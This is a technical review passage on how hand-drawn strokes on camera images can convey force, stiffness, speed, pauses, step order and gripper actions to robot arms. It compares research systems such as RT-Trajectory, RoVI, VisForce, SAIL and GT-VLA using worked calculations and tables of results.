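Many robot arms press on things by means of a simulated spring. van den Brandt, van Beek and Torta (2026), in *Visualizing Impedance Control in Augmented Reality for Teleoperation*, compare it to a rubber band between the gripper and its target position. If the target is inside a table, the gripper stops at the surface and the band stays stretched. Once the arm is still, the force is

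F = k × (x_target − x_actual)

where k is the stiffness in newtons per metre. (One newton is roughly the weight of a 100-gram object.) While the arm is moving, a damping term that depends on speed is added.

With k = 500 N/m and a target 10 mm below the tabletop, the gripper presses with 500 × 0.010 = 5 N. In principle, a user could ask for this force by drawing the line below the tabletop on an image from a side camera. At 1.7 mm per pixel, as in the earlier examples, the line would need to be about six pixels below the tabletop.

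| Stiffness | Target depth for 5 N | Force from one pixel | Force from a 10-pixel slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 N/m | 25 mm | 0.3 N | 3.3 N |
| 500 N/m | 10 mm | 0.8 N | 8.3 N |
| 3000 N/m | 1.7 mm | 5 N | 50 N |

On the stiffest arm, a one-pixel difference can change resting on the table into pressing on it with 5 N. Nobody can draw that precisely by hand, and the depth methods described earlier are also far too imprecise. At a stiffness of 500 N/m, a depth error of 5 cm, the tolerance in the 3D HAMSTER test, would produce 25 N of force if the target were too low, or no contact if it were too high.

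A softer arm presses less hard for the same position error, and van den Brandt and colleagues chose a stiffness of 200 N/m to prevent excessive forces. But stiffness also affects how closely the gripper follows the line. If friction resists with 2 N, the gripper trails its target by 10 mm at 200 N/m and by 0.7 mm at 3000 N/m. For wiping, the arm should be soft towards the table and stiff along its surface.

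The force also depends on the object's stiffness. *Compliance and Force Control for Computer-Controlled Manipulators* (1981) distinguishes softness built into the hardware from softness produced by the controller. A sponge is an example of the first. If the sponge and the arm each have a stiffness of 500 N/m, they share the 10 mm equally, and the force falls from 5 N to 2.5 N.

### Position in some directions, force in others

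The robot can also measure the force and control it directly. Raibert and Craig (1981), in *Hybrid Position/Force Control of Manipulators*, proposed doing this in some directions while controlling position in the rest. Their controller has the form

command = P((I − S)e) + F(S e_F)

where e is the error in position, e_F is the error in force, and P and F are the rules that correct them. S is a table with six switches on its diagonal, one for each direction of movement and each axis of rotation. A switch set to 1 selects force control, and 0 selects position control.

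The right settings depend on the contact. A table stops the gripper from moving down through it, so the robot can choose how hard to push down but not how far to move. Along the surface of a frictionless table, the robot can choose how far to move but not how hard to push, because there is nothing to push against. Raibert and Craig call these limits natural constraints, and they call the motions and forces that the user requests within them artificial constraints.

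| Task | Controlled by force | Controlled by position |
|---|---|---|
| Writing with a pen | Push into the paper | Both directions along the paper, all three rotations |
| Wiping with a flat block | Push into the table, two tilts | Both directions along the table, rotation about the vertical |
| Pressing a button | Push along the approach | Everything else |

*Automatic Derivation of an Optimal Task Frame* (2024) gives the split in the first row, which assigns one direction to force and five to motion. For the block, the robot controls the two tilts by force so that the block can settle flat against the table.

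A stroke doesn't set any of these switches, and its direction isn't enough to infer them, because the robot pushes perpendicular to the stroke when it wipes but along the stroke when it presses a button. If a line runs over a table and ends at the side of a box, the user may want the gripper to stop there, press on the box with a steady force, or move the box to a particular place.

Raibert and Craig tested their controller on two joints of an arm that pressed against a rigid surface while moving along it. They assumed valid constraints were given, and wrote that methods for choosing them "await further research". Researchers are still working on such methods. *Learning Physical Interaction* (2026), a survey, says that it can be hard to separate the directions to control by force from those to control by position in unstructured environments. *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision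 In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a policy to choose between force and position control.

The switches also require a set of axes. Featherstone (1999) counts six numbers for the position and orientation of those axes, plus the six switches, and argues that even this model isn't general enough to describe every contact. For a simple wipe, a depth camera could measure the slope of the surface, which would give the direction of the push, but the user would still have to specify whether to push and how hard.

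### Why a recorded path stops at the surface

Traces computed from robot recordings have the same gap, because they show where the gripper went but not where its operator told it to go. In *Mind the Gap*, Xu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied the difference between these two positions on a low-cost arm without force sensors. When they pressed the arm against a digital scale, the difference explained more than 95% of the variation in force (R² > 0.95) in every direction they tested.

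The arm's stiffness changed by 60 percent sideways and 81 percent vertically between a contracted and an extended pose. If a stiffness of 500 N/m rose by 81 percent, a target 10 mm below the table would produce about 9 N instead of 5 N. An arm that reaches outwards as it wipes could therefore press much harder at one end of a stroke than at the other, even with the target at a constant depth.

Xu and colleagues then trained policies on recordings of both the operator's commands and the arm's actual positions. The table shows successes out of 20 for policies based on π₀, the general-purpose robot policy.

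| Policy input | Policy output | Stiff button | Plug with hidden socket | All ink wiped off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual positions | Positions | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Actual positions | Commands | 18 | 8 | 4 |
| Positions and commands | Commands | 20 | 16 | 18 |

All the policies also received camera images. The first policy moved the gripper to the button and stopped at its surface, because that is where the gripper stopped in the recordings. The operators had pressed the button by commanding a position behind it. Gu and colleagues draw their traces from actual positions, so a planner following such a trace exactly would also stop at the surface. A policy that uses the trace only as guidance can still learn to push if its training actions include the commanded positions.

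The second policy pushed, but often at the wrong time. When wiping, it tended to start moving sideways before it was pressing hard enough. The third policy could compare its recent commands with the arm's response, and it learned to press first and then move.

Xu and colleagues point out that this comparison cannot replace a force sensor. Delay, friction and the weight of an object also make the arm deviate from its command. The comparison reflects contact force most reliably when the arm is nearly still. In another test, a policy used the effect of weight to sort identical-looking objects of 50 and 350 grams, and got 48 of 49 right.

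### Showing force to an operator

Several interfaces draw force on top of the operator's view. Most of them show the force the robot is applying rather than letting the user request one.

Shim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Now You Feel It, Now You See Me*, tested two such displays with 15 people, who wore a headset and steered two robot hands with their own hands, without feeling what the robot touched. One display, a heat map, coloured each fingertip according to the force on it. The other drew an arrow at each fingertip to show the direction and size of the force. Participants had to carry a paper cup 45 cm without creasing or dropping it.

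| Display | Successful | Creased | Dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 of 45 | 20 | 18 |
| Heat map | 14 of 45 | 16 | 15 |
| Arrows | 16 of 45 | 6 | 23 |

With arrows, people creased far fewer cups but dropped slightly more, though only the difference in creasing was statistically significant. They may have dropped more because they held the cups too loosely. They could see how hard they were gripping, but not how hard they should grip. Both displays made the task feel less demanding.

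van den Brandt and colleagues display the stretched rubber band instead. Their headset shows the target of each arm as a blue disk, joined to the arm by a blue line. The longer the line, the harder the arm pushes. The 17 participants used two arms without grippers to squeeze a 635-gram box from both sides and move it. If the coefficient of friction is 0.5, each arm has to press with at least 6.2 N to hold the box up, which at 200 N/m puts the target 31 mm inside the box. Without the display, an arm that is barely touching the box looks the same as one that is gripping it firmly.

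The display made lifting 24 percent faster but had no significant effect on sliding the box along the table, where a weak grip matters less. Eight participants said the disks sometimes blocked their view.

This display is close to a command, since the operator controls the force by moving the target. A drawing program could similarly let the user drag a target below the surface and show the resulting force as a number. To calculate the force, it would need the arm's stiffness in that pose, and a soft object would reduce the force further.

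### Marks that request a force

A stylus can record force while the user draws. Chen, Naceri and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous and Teleoperation Control of a Drawing Robot Avatar*, built a robot that copies a person's drawing onto paper as they make it. The tablet measures the stylus pressure P on a scale from 0 to 1, and the software converts it to a target force:

F = F_min + P × (F_max − F_min)

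With force limits of 1 and 5 N, for example, pressing the stylus at half the tablet's maximum pressure would give 3 N. Before drawing, the robot touches the paper in several places to find its plane, and it then always pushes at right angles to that plane. To draw with a pen, the hybrid controller needs only the position from the stroke, the force from the stylus pressure, and the direction of the force from the plane of the paper.

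The method depends on someone choosing sensible limits for the pen and paper. Chen and colleagues' user study compared camera positions, so it doesn't show how accurately people can control force this way. If the photograph showed an egg, the stylus would also be a poor guide to force, because the user would feel the hard tablet and not the shell.

*VisForce* (Lee and Lim, 2026) uses arrows to specify how hard a policy should grip. The robot hand has a camera at the wrist, and software draws an arrow at each fingertip in the camera image. Each arrow's length is proportional to the force that the finger's motor is applying. The policy also receives a goal image of the hand holding the object, with arrows for the desired forces. The software makes this image by removing the background from a demonstration frame and drawing the desired arrows on it.

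Lee and Lim compared this with two versions that gave the desired force as numbers in the text instruction. One still showed the current force as arrows, and the other gave that as numbers too. Each figure is the success rate over 20 attempts.

| Task | Both forces as numbers | Current force as arrows, desired force as text | Both forces as arrows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lift an egg | 35% | 40% | 70% |
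| Lift a toothpaste tube | 5% | 20% | 80% |
| Insert a cup, then pour from a bottle | 20% | 65% | 70% |
| Move bread with tongs | 5% | 20% | 55% |
| Stand a peg up and insert it | 5% | 20% | 40% |

On the last three tasks, a policy with no force information did just as well as the one that received both forces as numbers. For pouring, most of the improvement came from drawing the current force, perhaps because the bottle hid most of the fingertips from the camera. Drawing the desired force helped more with the tongs, which the hand had to grip with different forces at different stages. With only 20 attempts per condition, the gap between the last two columns could be due to chance for the egg, but that is very unlikely for the toothpaste.

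Besides the arrows, the policy needed cross-attention, an extra component that lets it compare the current image directly with the goal image. Without it, the same arrows gave success rates of 10, 5 and 15 percent on the last three tasks. The version given the desired force as text kept this component, so the way the policy combined the images mattered at least as much as the arrows did.

Lee and Lim set the desired forces in advance for each stage of a task, and during a test the user only selected the stage, so nobody drew these arrows by hand. A program could let the user set the force by stretching an arrow. But like the drawn axes in the previous section, an arrow that points towards the camera looks short, however large the force is. A number next to the arrow would show the size of the force.

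### Can a user choose the newtons?

The force settings for VisForce show how narrow the choice can be.

| Object | Too weak, slips | Suitable | Too strong, causes damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egg | 0.12 N | 0.4 N | 1.0 N |
| Toothpaste tube | 0.15 N | 0.4 N | 0.8 N |

These forces are for each of three fingers. Few people would know that an egg needs 0.4 N per finger, or that twice the suitable force makes a toothpaste tube leak. The numbers come from the motors of one hand, and Lee and Lim don't treat them as exact contact forces, so they may not apply to another gripper.

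A menu with "light", "medium" and "firm" would be easier to use, but each word would have to mean a different force for each object. In the same experiments, the medium setting for a rigid object was 1.0 to 1.4 N per finger, which would probably break the egg.

Choosing a stiffness is no easier than choosing a force, because a user would have to predict how far the object will give way as well as how hard the robot should push. Fasse and Broenink (1997) say in *A Spatial Impedance Controller for Robotic Manipulation* that impedance control, the spring-like method described above, had made only a modest impact on practice, partly because it is difficult to select suitable values for a task.

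Brouwer, Citron and colleagues (2025), in *Gentle Object Retraction in Dense Clutter*, set force limits by driving a robot into a plastic cup and a cardboard tea box until each was substantially damaged, three times per object, and averaging the largest forces. The resulting limits were 26 N for the total force on the robot's tool and 6 N at any one point on its touch sensors. They caution that these values don't suit every task.

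The operator who taught the robot to pull objects out of a crowded cabinet didn't have to choose a force value. A display turned red when the force reached 80 percent of a limit, and the operator backed off. Someone who draws a stroke before the robot moves can't react to such a warning, so the robot has to check the force against the limit.

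## Speed, duration and pauses

A path lists places in order, while a trajectory also gives the time at which the gripper should reach each one. A plain stroke doesn't include those times. In *Toward Efficient Trajectory Planning*, Kant and Zucker (1986) split motion planning into two steps, which they call the path-velocity decomposition. The robot first plans a path around stationary obstacles, then plans its speed along that path to avoid moving ones. If a person reaches across the table, the robot can keep to its path and wait for the hand to pass. The method depends on assumptions, such as that moving obstacles don't follow the robot. It also fails if the hand comes to rest on the path, because no choice of speed will get the robot past it.

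*Path-Constrained Trajectory Planning* (LaValle, 2020) describes motion along a given path at any moment by the progress s, from 0 to 1, and how fast s is changing. Many speed profiles therefore fit the same path.

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Make Code as Policy Great Again*, keep path and speed separate in a robot interface called URAI, which people can operate by drawing and AI agents by writing code. Each command has a path p(s) and a speed profile v(s), and software works out the timing from

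dt/ds = |p′(s)|/v(s)

where p′(s) is the rate at which the position changes with progress. A straight 40 cm path takes 4 seconds at a steady 10 cm/s and 40 seconds at 1 cm/s.

The formula doesn't work when the gripper stays in one place. During a pause, v is zero, so the formula divides by zero. When the gripper turns about its own centre, as it mostly does in pouring, p′ is zero, so the turn would take no time. URAI has separate timing rules for both cases.

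### Tasks that depend on speed

Suppose the robot carries a full cup 40 cm across the table, speeding up steadily for the first half and braking steadily for the second. If the move takes T seconds, the acceleration is 1.6/T² metres per second squared. The water surface tilts until its slope equals the acceleration divided by gravity. In a cup 8 cm wide, the water at one side rises by 0.4 mm if the move takes 4 seconds, 6.5 mm if it takes one second and 26 mm if it takes half a second. Real water also sloshes, so it would rise higher.

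Water may splash if the robot tilts the cup over the bowl quickly, while a slow tilt produces a trickle. If the user wants only half the water, the robot also has to turn the cup back at the right moment. Other tasks require it to wait, such as holding down a coffee machine's button for three seconds.

Throwing is even more sensitive to speed and timing. If a gripper moving horizontally at 1 m/s releases an object 20 cm above the table, the object lands about 20 cm away. At 2 m/s it lands about 40 cm away, and opening the gripper 50 milliseconds late moves the release point by 10 cm. URAI allows for this with a calibrated release delay. In ten trials of tossing six blocks into a bowl, the robot landed 55 of the 60 blocks and got all six in on seven trials.

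### What time colouring preserves

Gu and colleagues put some of the timing back by colouring the line. Its red value at time step t is

r = (t + 1)/T

where T is the total number of steps in the recording. Numbering the steps from zero, red rises from nearly 0 at the start to 1 at the end, which shows the direction of travel.

The colours also show relative speed. If the gripper takes three seconds to cover the first half of a line and one second to cover the second half, red climbs from 0 to 0.75 over the first half and from 0.75 to 1 over the second. The faster the colour changes along the line, the more slowly the gripper is moving. But this is speed across the picture, so a gripper moving away from the camera at a constant speed appears to slow down.

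Dividing by T removes the duration. At ten steps per second, a 4-second motion has 40 steps and a 40-second motion has 400. Halfway through, their red values are 20/40 and 200/400, both one half. The lines differ slightly at the very start, where the values are 1/40 and 1/400, about six shades apart out of 256. A policy could in theory use this difference, but it would be unwise to rely on it, and a hand-drawn line may not contain it. A single typed number, such as "10 seconds", would supply the duration if the policy had learned to use it.

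### Pauses on a single pixel

Suppose the gripper moves for two seconds, waits for four and moves for another two. At ten steps per second, the 40 steps of the pause all fall on one pixel, which can hold only one colour. The red value reaches 0.25 just before that pixel and continues from 0.75 just after it. The jump shows that half of the total time passed at that pixel, but not whether this was 4 seconds out of 8 or 40 out of 80.

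A jump in shade doesn't show that the gripper was waiting, either. The gripper also stays on one pixel when it turns in place or moves straight along the camera ray, so a four-second pour would leave the same jump as a four-second wait. Marking height in the green channel would reveal some of the motion along the ray. A line that crosses itself can also put two very different shades side by side.

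A pause at the end of the line would be easy to miss, because there is no later stretch to compare it with. Red might reach 0.5 on the way to the bowl and then jump to 1 at the final pixel.

### Colours for a hand-drawn stroke

For a recorded motion, the robot's time steps determine the colours. A hand-drawn stroke has no such time steps, so someone has to choose the colours. Gu and colleagues don't explain how their drawing tool assigns times to the points of the line.

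The simplest rule would be to spread the colours evenly along the line. This would show the policy the direction, but it would also indicate that the gripper moves across the picture at a constant speed and never pauses, even though the user had specified only the direction.

The tool could instead record when the mouse passed each point. But people draw quickly over easy stretches and slow down for detail, so the recorded speed partly reflects how hard the line was to draw. If a user draws for two seconds but stops for another second halfway to check where the bowl is, red would jump by a third of its range at that point, and a policy might treat the pause as an instruction to wait. Sometimes the user slows down where the robot should too, such as near the rim of a cup, but the software can't tell which slow stretches the user meant as instructions.

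Pen speed is more useful when the robot has to reproduce the act of drawing. *Interactive Generation of Dynamically Feasible Robot Trajectories from Sketches Using Temporal Mimicking* describes software that tries to match the timing of a sketch as well as its shape, within what the robot can physically do. In one demonstration, an industrial arm wrote a cursive "hello" from a mouse stroke 3.68 m long that had taken 12.13 seconds to draw, an average of 30 cm/s. In *Present Drawing* (2026), a pen plotter follows the strokes of an earlier drawing at a nearly uniform speed, without their original timing, and people who watched it said the motion seemed robot-like.

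For other tasks, asking for the speed separately is clearer. The URAI drawing program has a speed profile editor, so a user can draw the path at any pace and then slow down the part near the cup. The robot's motion limits can still override the requested speed. Ge and colleagues report good results for whole tasks, including ten successes in ten trials of pouring blocks, but they did not test how well people use the speed editor.

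### Resampling a trace by distance

Some systems remove timing deliberately. In GT-VLA, Zhong and colleagues resample every training trace to a fixed number of points, equally spaced along its length. In the earlier example, the first half of the line took three seconds and the second half took one. At ten steps per second, the recording has about 30 points on the first half and 10 on the second. After resampling to 20 points, each half has about 10. A pause disappears completely because it adds no length to the line.

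A fixed number of points is convenient for a neural network that generates traces, and even spacing describes the shape well. However, a policy that receives such a trace has to get its pace from another source, most obviously the demonstrations it was trained on. *AdaTempo* (2026) notes that policies trained on demonstrations can reproduce the tempo of those demonstrations as well as the motions.

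That tempo is usually slow. In *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, Li, Liu and Zhao (2026) found that human operators in a standard set of simulated tasks used only a third to two thirds of the movement the controller allowed at each step. They moved about as slowly far from the object as near it, and much of their slowness therefore had little to do with care. A policy trained on such data follows a user's drawn line at the operators' pace, whatever pace the user had in mind.

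### Running a policy faster than its demonstrations

The simplest way to speed up a policy is to merge neighbouring commands in the demonstrations and train on the result. Li, Liu and Zhao show why this eventually fails. Their simulated controller can move the gripper at most 5 cm along each axis per step. If two consecutive commands of 3 cm become one command of 6 cm, the arm moves only 5 cm. The policy is then trained on positions that the arm doesn't reach, and the mismatch can lead it into situations that its training data didn't cover.

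When Li, Liu and Zhao merged commands uniformly for a task of moving a can into a bin, 30 percent of the commands exceeded the limit at 1.5 times the original speed, 60 percent at twice the speed and 72 percent at three times. The retrained policies succeeded in 87, 60 and 1 percent of attempts at those respective speeds. They then tried merging at most two commands at a time, and only where the sum stayed within the limit.

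| Demonstrations | Move a can | Fit a nut on a peg | Hang a tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speed | 92% | 62% | 16% |
| 1.5 times as fast throughout | 87% | 72% | 8% |
| Twice as fast throughout | 60% | 64% | 0% |
| Merged within the limit | 96% | 76% | 24% |

The last row corresponds to demonstrations 1.25 to 1.5 times as fast as the originals. For the can, the average successful attempt fell from 5.5 seconds to 4.6. The gain is modest because it uses only the slack the operators left. The method worked less well with SmolVLA, a pretrained policy that works from camera images. SmolVLA's success rate fell from 87 percent at normal speed to 71 percent with the limit, and to 49 percent at double speed without the limit. All of these tests were in simulation.

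Real robots have further problems at speed. *SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen et al., 2025) ran policies at up to 3.2 times the demonstrators' speed on two kinds of robot. When an ordinary policy ran faster without other changes, the arm strayed from its path and knocked into cups, the gripper closed on nothing, and jerky motion shook fruit loose. In simulation, the extra momentum sometimes threw a can out of the robot's workspace.

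The arm could also run out of commands and stop. Such policies compute commands in batches, and the next batch must be ready before the robot finishes the current one. If a batch takes 0.4 seconds to compute and contains eight usable commands, each command has to last at least 50 milliseconds. If the demonstrations used 100 milliseconds per command, the robot can go no faster than double speed without pausing. A drawing could not remove these pauses, because they come from the time the computer takes to produce each batch.

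SAIL slows down when the gripper is about to open or close or when the motion is complicated, and it uses a controller that follows the path more closely. It succeeded in 48 of 70 attempts on real robots, compared with 34 for the ordinary policy run fast. The real-robot comparison did not include a policy at normal speed, so it does not show how much the extra speed reduced success. In simulation, SAIL lifted a cube four times as fast as the demonstrators but fitted a nut on a peg only 1.2 times as fast.

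SAIL did worse at wiping a board, with 7 successes in 10 attempts against 9. Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues suspect that its stiff controller couldn't adjust to sustained contact at speed. Their training data may also have contributed, because they used the positions the arm had reached rather than those the operator had commanded. In tests by Xu and colleagues, training on reached positions left the arm at the surface without pushing. With only ten attempts each, the difference could also be chance.

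Faster execution doesn't always reduce success. *Tri-Manual Visuomotor Imitation Learning of Robot Policies* (2026) reports results on six real tasks for a three-armed robot, such as hanging up a towel. A training method called DATS cut the average time of successful attempts from 83 to 48 seconds, while the number of successes rose from 126 to 129 out of 150 attempts.

Researchers disagree about which parts of a motion to speed up. *DemoSpeedup* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025) uses action entropy, which measures how much the plausible actions vary at a given moment. It treats low entropy as a sign that the task needs precision, speeds up the rest more, and reports policies up to three times as fast with no loss of success. Li, Liu and Zhao tested their version of this idea, not the original system, by merging commands in the high-entropy parts. The results were worse than with their own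 rule, because those parts included fast movements that could not be sped up further.

### Letting the user choose the speed

In most of these methods, software decides the speed. *RePace* (2026) compares six of them, and only two take a speed from the user. VOLT applies a speed factor that the user sets before training. *TempoVLA* (2026) describes a policy that takes the speed as an input while it runs, either from the user or from a VLM that slows the robot in risky phases. A drawing program could in principle send its speed profile to such a policy.

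The best speed also depends on how serious a failure is. *Same Path, Less Time* (2026) measures throughput, the number of successes per unit of time. If a robot takes 10 seconds per attempt and succeeds 90 percent of the time, it completes 5.4 tasks a minute. At 6 seconds and 60 percent, it completes 6. The higher speed may be worthwhile for sorting blocks, but a robot moving full cups of water would fail four times a minute instead of about once every two minutes.

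## Order of steps and gripper opening and closing

A line between a cup and a bowl doesn't show which of them the gripper should visit first. Carrying the cup to the bowl and carrying the bowl to the cup would produce the same line. L2D2 (Mehta et al.) avoids this by having users start every line at the gripper, which is visible in the picture. An arrowhead or colouring the line by time would also show the direction.

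### Crossings and repeated passes

If a line crosses itself, knowing where to start isn't enough to determine the route. Suppose the user draws a figure of eight on a tabletop for the robot to polish, starting at the top. The gripper can leave the top in either direction. When it comes down to the crossing, it can go straight across or turn sharply into the other side of the lower loop, and it will cover the whole line either way. Four routes therefore fit the drawing. Most people would assume that the gripper goes straight across, but that still leaves two routes, one for each starting direction.

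Time colouring can separate all four. If the loops are equally long and the speed is constant, the red value is 0.25 when the gripper first reaches the crossing and 0.75 when it returns. A policy can match the branch that ends just below 0.25 with the one that begins just above it. If the software of Gu and colleagues draws the pieces of the line in time order, the later colour covers the earlier one at the crossing, but this does little harm because both colours remain visible on either side.

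A drawing loses much more information when the gripper retraces its path. Suppose the robot wipes one strip of the table back and forth at a constant speed, in four passes.

| Pass | Direction | Red at the start | Red at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left to right | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | Right to left | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | Left to right | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 4 | Right to left | 0.75 | 1 |

All four passes cover the same pixels, so only the colours of pass 4 remain visible. The picture shows a single line from right to left, with red rising from 0.75 to 1. Three quarters of the time must have passed before the gripper left the right-hand end, but it could have spent that time making three passes, making one slow pass or waiting. If the speed were known to be constant, the policy could calculate the number of passes n, because the last pass takes 1/n of the time. In practice, the starting shades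 would soon be too close to tell apart as n increased. The last of ten passes starts at 0.900 and the last of eleven at 0.909, a difference of about two shades out of 256.

A user can avoid the problem by drawing a zigzag. At 1.7 mm per pixel, passes 5 cm apart are about 30 pixels apart in the image, so their colours stay separate. A zigzag works for wiping a whole table but not for scrubbing a single stain.

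The drawing program receives the points in order as the user draws, and loses that order only when it turns the points into a picture. L2D2 keeps the points as an ordered list. When Mehta and colleagues built their own version of RT-Trajectory for comparison, they gave the network the list instead of the picture because the network then needed less training data. In *RoboInter*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also found a small advantage for lists. They gave a policy the same plan either as text or as marks on the camera image. The text version scored 0.354 for how closely it matched recorded actions, against 0.344 for the marks, where 1 is a perfect score. They suggest that marks influence the policy less when the image is already full of detail.

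GT-VLA, by Zhong and colleagues, also reduces overlap by drawing only the part of the path that still lies ahead, starting at the gripper's current position, and redrawing it as the robot moves. In the figure of eight, the crossing would disappear once the gripper had finished the lower loop. But without colours, four remaining wipes would still look the same as two.

### RoVI's arrows, circles and step colours

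The RoVI symbols of Li, Gong and colleagues use colour to show the order of discrete steps. Green symbols belong to the first step, blue to the second and pink to the third, and users can add colours for further steps. An arrow starts where the gripper should take hold of an object and ends where the object should go. A circle marks something to pick up, press or turn (for turning, the user adds the curved arrow described earlier). If the robot has two arms, numbers show which arm should do what.

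For the pouring task, a user might draw a green arrow from the cup to the bowl, a blue circle and curved arrow for the tilt, and a pink arrow back to the table. The order stays clear even if the pink arrow crosses the green one.

The system turns the drawing into motion as follows:

1. A VLM receives the camera image with the drawing on it. It answers with a description of the task, a list of steps and a short Python program that calls functions such as move() and grasp().
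2. A separate detector, trained on 2,000 images, finds the start, the waypoints and the end of each symbol. The software groups these points by colour and adds a move from the end of each step to the start of the next.
3. A depth camera places the points in the room, and the program sends the gripper to each one in turn.

The VLM therefore selects the action, and the detector supplies its location. No symbol shows when the gripper should open or close, so the VLM also has to infer whether an arrow means carrying an object or pushing it.

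Li, Gong and colleagues tested the system on eight tasks with real robot arms, making ten attempts at each. The VLM was either GPT-4o or LLaVA-13B, a smaller model that they trained on 15,000 questions and answers about RoVI drawings. They compared the system with VoxPoser and CoPa, which take instructions in words.

| Real tasks | RoVI with GPT-4o | RoVI with trained LLaVA | VoxPoser | CoPa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
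| Four single-step tasks | 90% | 95% | 50% | 68% |
| Following a set path | 60% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| Three multi-step tasks | 80% | 83% | 27% | 30% |
| All eight | 83% | 88% | 35% | 45% |

(The published average for VoxPoser is 43.8 percent, but its scores on the eight tasks average 35.)

The drawings helped most with multi-step tasks and with following a path, but the comparison doesn't show how much the step colours contributed, because the drawings also pointed out the objects. VoxPoser and CoPa had trouble choosing between similar objects even in single-step tasks, and each extra step adds another chance of error. Comparing RoVI with a version that drew every symbol in one colour would have tested the colours better.

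RoVI was less reliable in some crowded scenes. On simulated cluttered tables, it succeeded in 70 and 60 percent of attempts at two single-step tasks and in all ten attempts at a multi-step task. The three comparison policies, which were given words or a picture of the goal, never completed the multi-step task and succeeded in at most 40 percent of attempts at the others.

Without moving a robot, Li, Gong and colleagues also checked whether VLMs described the task and its steps correctly. On the eight real tasks, GPT-4o was right 81 percent of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 70 percent and Gemini 1.5 Pro 68 percent. Untrained models with fewer than 13 billion parameters were never right. The researchers report that the large models were less accurate on tasks with more steps. Their clearest evidence is one long task, on which the three models scored between 55 and 67 percent. But GPT-4o scored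 90 and 100 percent on the other two multi-step tasks and only 40 percent on one single-step task, so the number of steps can't be the only difficulty.

The trained LLaVA described the real tasks correctly only 38 percent of the time, yet the robot using it succeeded in 88 percent of attempts. In most of its remaining mistakes, the model misidentified objects. Such a mistake is harmless if the program calls the right functions in the right order, because the detector supplies the positions.

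These VLMs date from 2024, but a later test suggests that reading motion from a drawn line remained hard for general-purpose models. When Li, Wang and colleagues asked VLMs multiple-choice questions about traces, Gemini 2.5 Flash got 49 percent right, compared with about 25 percent for guessing. Models trained on the researchers' own robot data got 79 to 82 percent.

### Marks for closing and opening

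RT-Trajectory adds gripper-state marks to the line, a green circle where the gripper closes and a blue one where it opens. For training, Gu and colleagues compute the circles from the robot's finger sensors. Let p be the measured position of the fingers and p̂ the position they were told to reach, with larger numbers meaning more closed. The software treats the gripper as grasping when

p̂ − p > 0 and p̂ > ε

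where ε is a threshold for a closing command. For example, on a scale from 0 (open) to 1 (closed), the software might command 1 while a cup stops the fingers at 0.6. The difference is then 0.4, and it persists for as long as the gripper holds the cup. A green circle goes at the last time step before both conditions become true, and the software finds the opening steps in a similar way.

The fingers also lag behind their command as they close, before they touch anything. As written, the rule would therefore put the circle near the start of the closing motion, whether or not the grasp succeeds.

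When people draw for RT-Trajectory, they click on the picture to add circles that mark where the gripper opens or closes. In L2D2, they select a point on the line and press an open or close button, and the software stores a 0 or a 1 with every point. The stored list works better if the robot picks up a cup, wipes underneath it and puts it back, because on a picture the closing and opening circles would land on the same spot and one would cover the other.

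Leaving out a mark can also be an instruction. Gu and colleagues give a swivel-chair example that resembled ordinary tabletop moves. The drawing had no mark for closing the gripper where it first touched the chair, and the policy kept the gripper open and pushed.

A mark that can only mean open or closed can't specify a partly open gripper, which the robot might need when it releases a can in a full drawer. The mark also doesn't show whether the arm should stop while the fingers move. If the gripper takes half a second to close and the arm keeps moving at 10 cm/s, the fingers finish closing 5 cm past the mark.

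### Picking up and putting down

GT-VLA's traces don't mark where the gripper opens or closes, so the traces for picking up and putting down are easily confused. Zhong and colleagues address this by naming the skill. A general-purpose VLM, Gemini 3.1 Pro, first splits the instruction into skills from a fixed list, such as picking up an object or opening a drawer. The name of the current skill then determines which action module the system uses. Each module is trained on only one kind of skill. The simulated tasks use five modules, for picking up, placing, opening, closing, and turning things on or off, while the real robot uses only the first two kinds. Another small network estimates from the camera image how much of the skill is complete, and the system starts the next skill when the estimate passes a threshold.

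Zhong and colleagues compared this with a version that used one module for all skills. The table shows success rates on simulated tasks that were not in the training data, with 500 attempts per group.

| Group of tasks | One module for all skills | A module for each skill |
|---|---|---|
| New goals | 28% | 39% |
| New arrangements | 41% | 51% |
| New objects | 28% | 42% |
| Average | 32% | 44% |

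The separate modules helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from avoiding confusion between picking and placing. The full system also had separate networks for drawing the traces, and more parameters. The single module also received the name of the skill as text, so it already had a way to tell the two apart. Marking the difference with green and blue circles on the traces would be simpler, and worth comparing with the separate modules.

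### Missed grasps and objects that move

The picture doesn't change while the user draws on it. If the line goes from the gripper to a cube and then to a basket, the picture still shows the cube on the table when the line reaches the basket. Mehta and colleagues point out that a robot trained only on such drawings would continue to the basket after missing the cube, because the drawings don't show the cube moving with the gripper.

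Their software fills in the missing motion with the rule described earlier, which moves any object near a closed gripper along with it. As a result, the data never include a raised, closed gripper with the cube still on the table, and the policy has no example of what to do after a miss. Physical demonstrations can provide such an example if they include a second try. The rule also works poorly for objects that move together. If the robot pushes a plate with cutlery on it, a fork on the far side may be too far from the gripper for the rule to move it, so it would stay behind in the data.

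RoVI's program has a similar weakness. It moves on to the next point once the gripper is close enough to the current one, but it doesn't check the object. If the cup slips out on the way to the bowl, the program can still continue to the next point.

In GT-VLA, the robot follows the list of skills without revising it. On the real robot, 42 percent of the failures in four-skill tasks were execution errors, such as the object slipping from the gripper. Zhong and colleagues suggest asking the VLM for a new plan from time to time so that the robot can recover, but they have not tested this.

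A policy can sometimes recover without a new plan. In one example from Gu and colleagues, the robot failed to open a drawer by its handle, then gripped the edge of the drawer and pulled it open. The drawing showed neither the second attempt nor the new grip, so both came from the policy.

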